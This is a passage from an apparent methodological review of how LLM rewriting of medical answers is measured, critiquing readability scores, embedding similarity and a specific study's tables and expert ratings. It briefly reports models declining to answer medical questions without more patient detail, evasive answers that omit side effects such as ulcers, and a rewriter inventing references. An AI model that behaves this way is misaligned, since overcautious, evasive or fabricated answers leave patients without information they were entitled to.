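Deleting the last sentence, which warns about fever and yellow skin, lowers the grade again, to 7.44, because that sentence contains many of the long words. Medical warnings often contain long words, so a rewriter that drops them will tend to appear to write more simply. The formulas also don't measure whether a word is familiar, so "stent" counts as easier than "banana" because it has fewer syllables.

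The scores are even less informative when the rewriter is told to lower them. Barone and colleagues told models to aim for lower Flesch-Kincaid and Fog scores in their "Empathy Prompt" and asked for short sentences in their rewriting prompt, so lower scores mainly show that the models followed instructions. They also had patients rate how easy each answer was to understand. These ratings are better evidence, although a person can find an answer easy and still misunderstand it. A direct test would be to ask readers what they would do next, for example when they would call the doctor.

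### Embedding similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers, so that texts with related meanings tend to get vectors pointing in similar directions. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides out the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Developers often choose a cutoff and accept any rewrite that scores above it.

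This method's score tends to follow wording more closely than meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a check from a working software system that was supposed to catch changes of meaning in rewritten instructions by flagging any with a similarity below 0.60. One test instruction began "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". Changing "withhold" to "administer" produced a score of 0.96, so the check accepted an instruction to give the drug to people with a possible heart problem.

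The check flagged none of the 56 instructions whose meaning had changed, the lowest of which scored 0.83. A stricter cutoff would hardly have helped, because faithful rewrites scored in the same range, between 0.87 and 0.99. The similarity scores were least useful for detecting a "must" that became a "should" and a changed quantity or unit, both of which matter a great deal in medical answers.

Reversing an instruction usually takes a change of one word, while restating it faithfully can change nearly all of them. In the examples Frias used, a reversed instruction shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, and a full faithful restatement shared about 6%. A good rewrite can therefore score lower on word overlap than a dangerous one. This is a serious problem for measuring a rewriting pass, because its purpose is to change the wording.

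Other papers also report high similarity scores for sentences that differ in meaning. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants, identical except that one described funding as something that "may very well be" available, had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" can also score as highly similar.

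Frias's results come from small sets of short instructions labeled by one annotator, and performance varies by embedding model. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original instruction, the two best models ranked the paraphrase as closer about 79 to 90% of the time. But using one of the stronger models in the original check didn't fix it, because word overlap isn't matched this way in ordinary rewrites. Embedding similarity is still useful for finding gross failures, such as a rewrite that answers a different question, but it can't establish that a rewrite has kept a dose or a "not".

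### Entailment in both directions

The two-way entailment test that Shu and colleagues used in training can also measure finished rewrites. Testing whether the original entails the rewrite detects additions, and testing the reverse detects omissions. The two scores should stay separate, because an average would hide which kind of error is more common.

ChatGPT's rewrites averaged 0.95 on the check for additions and 0.87 on the check for omissions. The lower score for omissions suggests that they left out information more often than they added it, though some tasks asked for shorter text.

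A rewriter can also get a high entailment score by copying the draft. Shu and colleagues therefore reported an edit ratio, the number of word-level edits divided by the number of words in the source. ChatGPT's ratio was only 0.13, so high entailment may reflect how little it changed the text.

Entailment models are more sensitive to words like "not" and "unless" than cosine similarity is, but they aren't reliable on every set of examples. When Frias tried one on the altered instructions, it ranked the faithful version above the altered one 83% of the time on one set but only 53% on a separately written set. Guessing would give 50%. A team should test any automatic measure on its own kind of text, preferably with examples written by someone outside the team. These should include pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, and pairs that mean the same thing but have few words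 in common.

### Checking claim by claim

A more informative method splits the draft and the rewrite into separate claims and compares them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split answers in a similar way to check facts against outside sources, but here the only source is the draft. Consider an invented draft about stopping a medicine:

> Stopping this drug suddenly may cause seizures. Reduce the dose gradually. Take at least two weeks. Call your doctor if a tremor starts.

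And the rewrite:

> You can ease off the drug over two weeks. Call your doctor if you feel shaky.

The rewrite is friendlier, and its Flesch-Kincaid grade is about 1.5, down from 3.6. The table shows what happened to the draft's four claims.

| Claim in the draft | In the rewrite | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping suddenly may cause seizures | Missing | No |
| Reduce the dose gradually | "ease off" | Yes |
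| Take at least two weeks | "over two weeks" | No |
| Call the doctor if a tremor starts | "if you feel shaky" | Yes |

The rewrite keeps two of the draft's four claims (50%). The reverse check is whether the draft supports each claim in the rewrite. It supports two of the three (67%), easing off the drug and calling if shaky. It doesn't support doing this over two weeks, because two weeks was the minimum in the draft but is the whole schedule in the rewrite. Someone who needed six weeks could follow the rewrite and come off the drug far too fast.

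The two percentages correspond to the two directions of entailment, but this method also identifies the claims that failed. The percentages depend on how the checker splits text into claims, so results are comparable only when it splits every text by the same rules. If it treats "ease off the drug over two weeks" as a single claim, the rewrite makes two claims and the draft supports only one, and the same rewrite scores 50% instead of 67%. The percentages also give every claim equal weight, although losing the seizure warning is much worse than losing a greeting. A team can list the kinds of claim that a rewrite must never lose, such as doses and reasons to seek help, and count those separately. Changes in how sure a claim sounds also need a separate measure that compares the two wordings directly.

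A strict checker could also reject "shaky" as a match for "tremor", because a tremor is a visible, rhythmic shaking, while people may say they feel shaky when they are just hungry or nervous. The rewrite would then keep only one claim out of four.

### Human ratings and disagreement

Experts can recognize that a missing warning matters, but their ratings depend on what they see and which qualities they rate. The medical experts recruited by Barone and colleagues saw a question and an answer, without the draft, and rated the answer's accuracy, style and precision. These ratings measure whether a rewrite is correct, not whether it is faithful to the draft. An expert could rate the seizure rewrite as fairly accurate without knowing that the draft had contained a warning.

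Shu and colleagues had raters compare each rewrite with a reference text and score how well it preserved the content, from 0 to 2. A rewrite could score 2 even if it had lost "one or two elements of the meaning", so a ten-sentence answer that lost only its seizure warning would qualify. Models averaged about 1.8, but their rewrites could still have had serious omissions.

A stricter rule doesn't make people agree. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (October 2026), Wu, Ho and colleagues had a model rewrite claims from scientific papers. Some rewrites were meant to persuade reviewers and others to sound more cautious. In two further conditions, the model inserted a single word, either a hedge such as "seemingly" or a decoration such as "noteworthy". In every condition, they told the model not to change the factual content.

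Four co-authors of the paper then judged whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. Under their guidelines for hard cases, a rewrite changed the meaning if any possible evidence could support one version but not the other. By this test, changing "20% better" to "approximately 20% better" alters the meaning, because a result of 19% would fit only the second, but changing "outperforms" to "fantastically outperforms" does not. In the seizure example, "over two weeks" clearly changes the meaning, because a six-week schedule fits the draft but contradicts the rewrite.

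The researchers made 391 judgments on 282 claims and found the rewrite consistent in 81.8% of them. The figure was 90.0% for a single decorative word and 74.5% for persuasive rewriting. These figures may be too high, because for the two cautious conditions they sampled only rewrites that had passed a filter. The filter removed about a quarter of the rewrites because they had a new hedge just before a number, unit or comparison.

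On the 109 claims that two people judged, they agreed 78.9% of the time. That sounds high, but people who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these claims, 83% of the judgments were "consistent". Two people answering at random at that rate would both say "consistent" 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.83) and both say "inconsistent" 3% of the time (0.17 × 0.17), so they would agree on about 72% of claims by chance. The researchers agreed on 78.9%, which gives a kappa of (0.789 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or 0.25. This means their agreement exceeded chance by only a quarter of the maximum possible amount.

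Kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, as it does here. Wu and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, at 0.71. They conclude that the judges agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which rewrites had them. The judges also varied in strictness. One found a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%, although they weren't all judging the same claims. A reported fidelity of 95% could therefore reflect a lenient reviewer as much as a good rewriter. It's safer to have at least two people judge the same pairs under a written rule, and to publish how often they disagreed.

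### Checking long documents

Few teams have the resources to have people compare every sentence of a long text. In *Style Over Substance?* (October 2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in four styles to find out whether AI reviewers favor confident writing. The experiment depended on the content staying the same, so they used four automatic methods to check for changes.

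The researchers split each paper into passages, matched each passage with the most similar one in the other version, and averaged the embedding similarities. To test whether technical terms survived, they compared how often words and word pairs occurred in the two versions, giving more weight to rare ones. They also ran AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text factually supports another, in both directions and averaged the results. They calculated the share of sentences left unchanged, which ranged from 57.1% to 80.2% depending on the style.

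The low-confidence style shows how much the choice of measure matters. These rewrites contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, up from 1.5 in the originals. Embedding similarity was still almost perfect at 0.998, and the comparison of words gave 0.993, but AlignScore was 0.895, the lowest for any style. AlignScore rose to 0.935 when the team removed hedges and words of emphasis before scoring, so the hedges explain only part of the gap.

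Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret the scores as evidence that the rewrites largely preserved the scientific content. That is reasonable for an average over whole papers, but an average can't rule out individual errors. Reversing the meaning of one sentence in a 300-sentence paper would barely change any of these scores. A chatbot's answer is much shorter, and a user may act on any sentence in it, so the same averages would be less reassuring.

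### Compare each rewrite with its own draft

Whatever the measure, the effect of a rewriting pass is the difference it makes to the draft it received:

effect = score of the rewrite − score of its own draft

Published results don't always compare a rewrite with the draft it came from. Barone and colleagues report that GPT-5's rewrites of physicians' answers had an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 10.30, 6.61 lower than the 16.91 average for answers GPT-5 wrote without a draft. The physicians' drafts averaged 11.47, so rewriting lowered the grade by 1.17. Most of the reported drop is the difference in grade between GPT-5's own answers and the physicians'.

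Comparing a rewrite of a physician's answer with a model's direct answer can make the rewriter look unusually faithful. The rewrite will nearly always resemble the physician's answer more closely, because only the rewriter was given that answer. The comparison therefore can't show whether the rewriter kept the facts.

A developer deciding whether to add a rewriting pass or simply ask the upstream model for a kinder answer should compare rewritten answers with direct answers to the same questions. The comparison has to cover truth, tone and clarity. It can't use fidelity, because a direct answer has no draft to be faithful to.

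Keeping the results for individual pairs also helps. If 99 rewrites keep every claim and one loses half of its claims, including a seizure warning, the average share of claims kept is still 99.5%. Someone should read the lowest-scoring pairs before trusting that average.

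## The main test on medical answers

In April 2026, Barone and colleagues published a test of rewriting on about 100 medical questions, using five models. They measured tone, reading level and similarity to the original answers, and had medical experts and patients rate the results. They conclude that rewriting is a "robust post-hoc alignment mechanism", meaning a dependable way to improve an existing answer, and that it works "without degrading semantic fidelity".

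Their data support a weaker conclusion. People wrote all the drafts, so none of the results come from rewriting a model's answer. The largest reported gains in reading level come from comparing rewrites with answers that models wrote without a draft. The gains over the original drafts are much smaller, and some models made the text harder to read.

### Where the drafts came from

Half of the questions came from MedQuAD, a collection of 47,457 questions and answers from the websites of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman built it by downloading web pages and automatically generating questions from the section titles, as they describe in *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (2019). A section on the symptoms of Langerhans cell histiocytosis, for example, became the answer to "What are the symptoms of Langerhans Cell Histiocytosis?"

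The "physician answers" in this half of the study are therefore passages from public health websites, and no patient had asked the questions. Some passages are also untidy. One about the same disease opens with key points and body parts separated by dashes, left over from a list on the web page. A model will improve this a great deal just by turning it into ordinary sentences, which takes no special skill at tone.

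Barone and colleagues left out three parts of the collection because their style differed from the rest. One was the section on drugs, so the test probably contained few answers about doses and drug interactions, where a small change of wording can do the most harm. They then removed passages with extreme reading scores, sorted the rest into 50 groups by reading level, length and vocabulary, and took the most typical item from each. The resulting sample covered the ordinary range well but left out the hardest passages, which might have gained most from simpler wording.

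The other 50 questions came from iCliniq, an online consultation service where patients describe their own problems and licensed physicians reply. An AI model sorted the questions into five levels of urgency, and the researchers chose ten from each level. Comparing results across the levels could show whether rewriting works less well for emergencies, but the researchers leave that comparison for future work.

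The five models were Mixtral, an open general-purpose model; Med-PaLM 2, which Google trained for medicine; GPT-5; Gemini 2.5 Pro; and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced the three commercial general-purpose ones. Each model was supposed to answer every question directly under two prompts and then rewrite the physician's answer. Gemini often declined to answer directly without more information about the patient, so the study reports only rewrites for that model.

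### What the prompts asked for

The "Base Prompt" told each model to write in a formal, scientific tone, in the third person, in continuous prose without bullet points, so it was not the neutral reference point for default behaviour that the researchers describe. GPT-5's answers under this prompt were at a postgraduate reading level, mostly because of these instructions. The prompt also told the models to always use "the provided context", but the template contains only the question. This mismatch may have contributed to Gemini's refusals and to the hedging in Claude's answers.

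"Plain-language prompt" would be a more accurate name for the "Empathy Prompt". The published prompt has instructions to use simple language, short sentences and common words, and to lower the scores on the two readability formulas. It doesn't mention empathy, feelings or support, although Barone and colleagues describe it as an instruction to be more emotionally aware. In their appendix, they call it a "Clarity-Focused Prompt". They had predicted that it would improve readability indirectly, through a change of style, even though it includes explicit instructions to optimize readability.

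The rewriting prompt contained the question and the physician's answer, with instructions to make the answer easier for a non-expert to understand, keep the meaning identical, add no new information, and use a "professional, supportive tone". The other two prompts contained no request for support of any kind. A rewrite could therefore sound warmer than a plain-language answer because the model had a draft to work from or because its prompt included a request for warmth. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to request a supportive tone in both prompts.

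### Reading level compared with the drafts

Barone and colleagues set out to test whether rewrites are easier to read than the physicians' originals, but most of the improvements they cite as evidence are between a model's formal direct answers and its rewrites. The table instead compares the rewrites with the originals, for the four models whose averages are in the paper or can be calculated from it.

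| NIH set | Reading grade | Change from drafts | Fog index | Change from drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' drafts | 11.47 | | 12.82 | |
| GPT-5 rewrites | 10.30 | −1.17 | 12.41 | −0.41 |
| Med-PaLM 2 rewrites | 10.56 | −0.91 | 12.16 | −0.66 |
| Mixtral rewrites | 11.18 | −0.29 | 12.45 | −0.37 |
| Claude rewrites | 13.24 | +1.77 | 15.68 | +2.86 |

Claude's rewrites were almost two grades harder to read than the drafts, even though Claude was prompted to use short sentences and accessible vocabulary. The paper counts this as an improvement because Claude's formal direct answers were even harder to read, at grade 14.26.

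On this set, asking for a plain answer worked about as well as rewriting. GPT-5's plain-language answers averaged a grade level of 10.04, slightly easier than its rewrites. Claude's averaged 11.31, nearly two grades easier than its rewrites. Rewrites were slightly easier than plain-language answers for Med-PaLM 2 (10.56 against 10.72) and Mixtral (11.18 against 11.88).

The results for the consultations were different. GPT-5's rewrites lowered the average reading grade of the physicians' replies from 12.50 to 10.65. When GPT-5 was asked for plain-language answers instead, they averaged 13.06, harder to read than both the rewrites and the physicians' replies.

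Gemini's rewrites of the consultations had a Fog index of about 14.4, nearly two grades harder than the physicians' replies it started from, which scored 12.60. The paper again reports a significant improvement, because it compares the rewrites with GPT-5's formal answers, which scored 17.60. Claude's rewrites scored about 9.2, so they were easier to read than the physicians' replies, although its rewrites of the NIH set had been harder to read than the drafts. Claude had the same prompt both times, so a team can't assume that a rewriter that works on one kind of answer will work on another.

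Small differences in these figures deserve some caution because the paper contains several reporting errors. It lists GPT-5's formal answers to the consultation questions as 5.44 grades and 7.57 Fog points harder than the physicians' replies, but those are the gaps on the NIH set. The paper's consultation averages give gaps of 5.10 and 5.00. It also reports that the plain-language prompt lowered Mixtral's grade on the NIH set by 2.41, but the averages it gives, 12.91 and 11.88, differ by only 1.03.

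### Tone compared with the drafts

The study measured sentiment with tabularisai's *robust-sentiment-analysis*, a classifier whose page lists product reviews, customer feedback and social media among its subjects, but not medicine. This table shows the percentage of texts that the classifier labelled very negative. The figures for the physicians' drafts were 37% on the NIH set and 6% on the consultations.

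| Model | NIH: formal answer | NIH: plain-language answer | NIH: rewrite | Consultations: formal answer | Consultations: plain-language answer | Consultations: rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% | 22% | 22% | 28% | 16% | 0% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Mixtral | 43% | 24% | 22% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude | 82% | 48% | 56% | 6% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini | – | – | 16% | – | – | 4% |

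On the NIH set, the share of very negative answers fell from 37% in the drafts to between 16 and 22% in the rewrites from four of the models. Working back from the percentages gives 19 very negative drafts and 8 to 11 very negative rewrites per model. These counts are small, but the drop across all four models is somewhat reassuring. With Claude's rewrites, the number of very negative answers rose to 28.

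A rewrite can get a better label without having a gentler tone. A passage listing the symptoms of a rare cancer may leave the very negative category because the rewrite is gentler, uses everyday words for the same symptoms, or omits some of them. For three models, the plain-language answers also scored almost as well as the rewrites on this set, and for Claude they scored better.

The tone of the consultations left little room for improvement, since 84% of the physicians' 50 replies were neutral and only three were very negative. Most of the rewriters made those three less negative and left the rest neutral. Gemini changed the tone far more. The share of neutral replies fell to 52%, while positive replies rose from none to 18% and negative ones from 10% to 26%. Making some answers more positive and others more negative could be a problem for a service that wants a consistent voice.

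The emotion classifier showed a much larger effect. It labeled "caring" as the main emotion in 7.8% of the NIH drafts (about four passages), compared with 76.5% (about 39) of each model's rewrites, for both Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2. For plain-language answers, the figures were 52.9% for Mixtral and 41.2% for Med-PaLM 2. This fits the prompts, since only the rewriting prompt asked the model to be supportive.

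Caring was already more common in the consultations, where about a third of the physicians' replies showed it, and Mixtral's rewrites raised that share to 92%. But GPT-5 also reached 92% when it answered these questions directly under the formal prompt. Apparently it can sound caring to a patient describing a personal problem without a draft or a request for warmth. Rewriting answers like GPT-5's would add almost nothing by this measure.

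"Disapproval" was the main emotion in about four of the NIH drafts. For most models' answers, the number was lower. Barone and colleagues describe this as a weakening of corrective cues. The classifier can't show whether a rewrite phrases an instruction such as "do not take this drug with alcohol" more gently or has lost it.

### Why the rewrites resemble the physicians' answers

The claim that rewriting preserves meaning rests mainly on embedding similarity. On the NIH set, GPT-5's rewrites had an average similarity of 0.92 to the physicians' answers, compared with 0.79 for its formal direct answers. The other models' rewrites ranged from 0.85 to 0.91. On the consultations, rewrites ranged from 0.84 for Claude to 0.93 for Med-PaLM 2. The researchers conclude that rewriting is the most effective way to match what clinical experts say.

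This result was almost guaranteed, because only the rewriter had seen the text used for the comparison. Another reason the direct answers scored lower is that two people can answer the same medical question correctly with different facts, for example if one writes mostly about a disease's causes and the other about its treatment.

The comparison also can't show that rewriting preserves fidelity, because every rewrite scored below 1.00, the draft's similarity to itself. The score doesn't distinguish new wording from lost or altered facts. Frias's reversed instructions, tested with other embedding models, scored in about the same range as these rewrites.

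On the consultations, the similarity measure barely distinguished rewrites from new answers. GPT-5's formal direct answers, generated without access to the original replies, had an average similarity of 0.85 to them, while Claude's rewrites of those replies had 0.84. Either Claude changed the replies a great deal or the measure mainly reflects that both texts discuss the same condition.

The study's embedding model, pritamdeka's *BioBERT-mnli-snli-scinli-scitail-mednli-stsb*, may not have processed the whole of each answer. By default, it accepts at most 100 tokens. The software library it runs on cuts longer texts down to the first tokens that fit, according to Sentence Transformers' *Computing Embeddings*, which also estimates that 512 tokens correspond to about 300 to 400 English words, so 100 tokens would be about 60 to 80 words. *MedLM* (2024) reports that answers in the full MedQuAD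 collection run from 50 words to more than 4,000.

Barone and colleagues don't say whether they changed the default or split long answers into parts. If they did neither, the similarity scores for most long answers would depend only on the opening sentences. *MedLM* notes that the most relevant information usually comes first in these answers, but a rewrite could still drop a final paragraph on when to call a doctor without lowering its similarity score.

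The researchers' discussion section contains no check of individual facts, though they say the further analyses there make up for the details this measure misses. Luo and colleagues, who also had models edit physicians' replies, scored factual accuracy separately from empathy.

### The expert ratings

The study's best evidence about accuracy comes from medical professionals, who rated each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it. This table shows their average accuracy ratings beside the patients' ratings of whether they would trust the answer.

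| Text | NIH: accuracy | NIH: trust | Consultations: accuracy | Consultations: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' drafts | 5.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 4.60 |
| GPT-5, plain-language answer | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.50 | 4.85 |
| GPT-5, rewrite | 4.00 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 4.95 |
| Claude, plain-language answer | 4.50 | 3.80 | 1.50 | 4.75 |
| Claude, rewrite | 4.00 | 4.60 | 3.00 | 4.90 |
| Med-PaLM 2, plain-language answer | 4.50 | 4.40 | 1.50 | 4.55 |
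| Med-PaLM 2, rewrite | 4.50 | 4.70 | 3.00 | 4.88 |
| Mixtral, plain-language answer | 4.00 | 4.60 | 2.00 | 4.40 |
| Mixtral, rewrite | 5.00 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 4.75 |
| Gemini, rewrite | 4.00 | 4.70 | – | – |

Rewrites that preserved everything should have scored about as well as the drafts. On the NIH set, the rewrites scored between 4.00 and 5.00, and only Mixtral's matched the drafts. On the consultations, all four models' rewrites averaged 3.00, two points below the original replies. These scores seem to conflict with the claim that rewriting doesn't degrade fidelity, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

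There are too few ratings, though, to prove that the rewrites were inaccurate. Each of the four averages of 3.00 has a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 2.83. One score of 1 and one of 5 would give these figures, because the standard deviation of two scores is the difference between them divided by the square root of 2 (4 / 1.414 = 2.83). The experts' other ratings in the paper also fit pairs of scores. Apart from zero, their only standard deviations are 0.71, 1.41, 2.12 and 2.83, which are the values for two whole-number scores that differ by one, two, three or four points.

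Each average therefore seems to come from just two scores, one from each of two experts, though the paper says only that the number of evaluators was limited. If so, the consultation rewrites averaged 3.00 for accuracy because one expert gave them the highest possible score and the other gave them the lowest. The second expert may have spotted a serious error or used the scale differently, but the average doesn't show which.

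Some of the published values can't be right. Med-PaLM 2's consultation rewrites have an average precision score of 4.00 with a standard deviation of 2.83. No set of scores between 1 and 5, the limits of the scale, could produce that combination. If there were only two scores, for example, they would have to be 2 and 6. Several direct answers on the NIH set have an average style rating of 4.50 with no spread, which is impossible if the experts gave whole numbers.

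It isn't fully clear who the experts were. The tables label their ratings as human, and the appendix describes an online form for medical professionals. But elsewhere the paper refers to "simulated expert assessment", and it lists involving certified clinicians as future work.

The paper's conclusion that no model surpassed the physicians on accuracy is also less informative than it sounds, because the physicians' answers received 5.00, the highest possible score, on every expert measure in both sets.

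A high accuracy rating doesn't guarantee a complete answer. Claude's formal direct answers on the NIH set scored 5.00, although many were evasive. Asked about the side effects of ibuprofen, Claude wrote that some people may notice "discomfort or sensitivity". This isn't false, but it omits the ulcers that the physician's answer listed along with stomach pain and nausea.

Even so, one comparison in the table favors rewriting. On the consultations, the plain-language answers from Claude, Med-PaLM 2 and Mixtral averaged only 1.50 to 2.00 for accuracy, and neither expert scored any of them above 3. The same models' rewrites averaged 3.00. A plausible explanation is that a physician's draft helps a model that would otherwise have to answer a personal medical question by itself, but each figure is based on only two scores, which is too few to establish this.

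### The patient ratings

Patients saw about 30 questions, each followed by several answers in random order. They rated each answer for ease of understanding, trust and tone without knowing whether a physician or a model had written it. The paper doesn't give the number of patients.

The patients strongly preferred the rewrites on the NIH set. The physicians' passages scored 2.10 for ease of understanding, 2.50 for trust and 2.30 for tone. The rewrites scored 4.40 to 4.60 for ease, 4.50 to 4.70 for trust and 4.20 to 4.90 for tone. Gains of around two points on a five-point scale are very large, and because the patients didn't know the source of the answers, a general liking or distrust of AI can't easily explain them.

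The reading grades can't explain why patients found the rewrites easier to understand. Claude's rewrites were nearly two grades harder than the drafts by the formula, but patients rated them 4.60 for ease of understanding, against 2.10 for the drafts. Patients also found GPT-5's formal answers, at grade 16.91, easier to understand than the drafts, at grade 11.47. One likely reason is that the drafts were fragments of web pages, some with broken lists, while the models wrote complete answers to the questions. If so, much of the gain came from tidying up, and a rewriter won't get that gain from a draft that is already well organized.

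The consultations are better evidence for that case because the physicians wrote their replies to real patients. Even before rewriting, the replies scored 4.60 for trust, 4.70 for ease and 4.65 for tone. Rewriting raised trust by 0.15 to 0.35 points and the other two ratings by similar amounts. GPT-5's rewrites scored close to the maximum on all three, but its plain-language answers scored only about 0.1 lower.

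In Barone and colleagues' tables, trust in the rewrites rose by at least 2.0 points over the drafts on the NIH set and by at most 0.35 on the consultations. Yet they report that the largest gains came from the consultations. They may have compared the final scores, which were higher for the consultations, instead of the improvements.

Patients' trust also didn't match the experts' accuracy ratings. Claude's plain-language answers to the consultation questions scored 1.50 for accuracy, but patients rated their trust in these answers at 4.75, slightly higher than for the physicians' own replies. This isn't surprising, since patients can't be expected to spot medical errors, but it means a rewriting pass could raise trust in a wrong answer as easily as in a right one. The researchers warn that a more emotional style may make people feel supported while hiding the limits of the model's knowledge.

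### What can be concluded from it

Barone and colleagues acknowledge that they tested small, specially chosen sets of English questions on a handful of models, and that their sentiment and emotion classifiers weren't built for medical text. They add that the small number of experts limits the statistical strength of the ratings. These caveats are fair, but they don't cover the choice of baseline, the wording of the prompts, or the advantage a rewriter has when the similarity test uses its own draft.

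The study's best-supported finding is that people prefer a model's version of an institutional health page to the original. An organization that publishes many such pages has good reason to try rewriting them with a model, if someone checks the facts. There is also decent evidence that a rewriting prompt can make text sound more caring, although the change from the drafts was large only in the classifier's results for Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2.

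The effect on reading level depended on the model and the kind of draft. The best rewriters lowered it by one or two grades, but Claude raised it on one set and Gemini on the other. A team would have to measure the effect on its own answers before relying on rewriting to lower the reading level.

The study can't settle whether to add a rewriting pass to a chatbot, because no model in it rewrote its own answer or another model's. GPT-5's formal answers would have been good drafts for such a test because, at a grade 17 reading level, they left far more room for simplification than the physicians' answers did. A rewriter might have lowered that level by much more than one or two grades, but it could also have dropped more technical detail. Barone and colleagues have made their code and data public, so another team could give those answers to a rewriter and compare each result with its draft,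 claim by claim.

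## Other evidence on tone and clarity

Outside the medical study, the effects of rewriting depend heavily on the instruction. Models told to simplify a text usually make it easier to read, though often by less than instructed. A model told only to "improve" a text can make it harder to read. Most of the research below used models from 2024 or earlier, and only some of it examined models rewriting model-written text.

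### Improving a text can make it harder to read

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had models rewrite student essays and short arguments, all written by humans. The prompt contained the topic, three example revisions and an instruction to improve the argument, but nothing about clarity, tone or the intended reader.

The most detailed analysis covered the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Its rewrites raised the Flesch-Kincaid grade by 29 to 42% on the essays and by 57% on the short arguments. A 30% rise would take a text from grade 10 to grade 13. The rewritten essays had fewer words per sentence, which lowers the grade, but their words were about a quarter longer on average, which raised it more. Smaller models made the texts easier to read, and the researchers found no pattern that explained the difference.

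The English texts became slightly less positive on average, with sentiment scores falling from 0.132 to 0.114 on a scale from −1 to +1. Of the 749 texts, 335 had their score fall by over 20% and 211 had it rise by over 20%. Huber and Niklaus report a fall on every English collection, but their table for Llama 3.1 shows almost no change on one set of essays and a 41% rise on another. It also shows an average fall of 1,158% on a third set, because one original scored close to zero and dividing by such a small number inflates the percentage. Differences in the raw scores are therefore safer to compare.

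Two of the researchers compared originals and rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. They may have been responding to better organization, since the model often added headings and merged related sentences. But it also invented extra references for some texts that already had them. "Improve this answer" is a poor instruction for a rewriting pass because it doesn't specify what counts as better. In this case, the model used longer words.

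### Simplifying health texts

Telling models to simplify gave better results, but the results varied widely between models. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability*, Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues (2026) took 60 German health web pages written for the public and told four chatbots to simplify them for someone with no medical knowledge "without reducing the content". The original pages averaged 35.9 on a German version of the Flesch reading ease score, where higher numbers mean easier text. The target was 60, an eighth-grade level.

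| Version | Change in reading ease | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages | – | 1,409 |
| Microsoft Copilot | +13.1 | 1,040 |
| GPT-3.5 | +9.1 | 278 |
| GPT-4o | +4.9 | 423 |
| Le Chat | −2.2 | 570 |

(The paper gives GPT-4o's average length as 749 words, which is longer than any of its 60 rewrites. The table uses the average of the individual lengths.)

None of the chatbots reached the target on average. GPT-3.5 cut the pages by 80% despite an instruction to keep the content. Much of its output was closer to a summary, which may account for some of its gain.

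Copilot's rewrites were both the easiest to read and the longest. It accepted only 4,000 characters at a time, so the researchers had to give it the longer pages in pieces. That may have helped by making it less likely to summarize. The comparison can't separate the effect of shorter inputs from other differences between the chatbots, but a team with long drafts could easily test it.

The researchers also tried a longer prompt, in which a user said they had read a page about stroke treatment and hadn't understood the terminology. On a small sample, the output was harder to read than with the shorter prompt.

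Some rewrites contained plain errors. Copilot's version of a page on endometrial cancer called it the most common cancer among women in Germany, but breast cancer is more common. The three reviewers had backgrounds in medical informatics rather than medicine and often disagreed about accuracy (a kappa of 0.26), so the study can't show how common such errors were.

#### Models simplifying their own leaflets

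Kufta and Djalilian (2025), in *Enhancing Patient Education with AI*, tested something much closer to rewriting a chatbot's answers. They had three models each write leaflets on 15 eye conditions. In the same conversation, they then asked each model to reword its leaflet "at a 6th-grade reading level" and keep the length similar. They averaged the scores from several readability formulas to get a single grade level.

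| Model | Draft | Rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.8 | 8.3 | −2.5 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 12.2 | 11.2 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.2 | 9.3 | −3.9 |

Rewriting made every model's answers easier to read, but every average stayed well above sixth-grade level. On a separate reading ease score, seven of the 30 rewrites by Copilot and Llama reached the sixth-grade range, on topics such as cataracts and short-sightedness. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's existing human-written leaflets averaged grade 8.0, and the best model's rewrites came close to that level but did not reach it.

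The original prompt had also asked for text that patients of all educational backgrounds could read easily, yet the drafts came out at about grade 11 to 13. The second request, which came after the draft and named a grade, worked better. Naming sixth grade in the original prompt might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't test that.

In a comparison of the rewrites on one rare condition with the academy's leaflet, the academy acknowledged that experts are uncertain about the cause and emphasized that treatment can't slow the disease itself, while the rewrites did neither. Without a comparison with the models' first drafts, it is unclear whether the rewriting removed these points or the drafts never had them.

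#### Simplicity in the first prompt or in a rewrite

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models in generating and optimizing educational materials*, tested newer models, including ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on materials about home oxygen for newborns. The materials were for Chinese families, in which grandparents with little schooling often share the care. Six models were told to use everyday words and short sentences to rewrite 20 articles that hospitals, doctors and health media had published on WeChat. The models also wrote their own leaflets from two prompts. The first asked for something families could easily understand. The second was stricter, ruling out professional terms and asking for the lowest possible reading difficulty.

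Two senior neonatal nurses rated the texts without knowing their source. The table gives the range of the six models' median scores.

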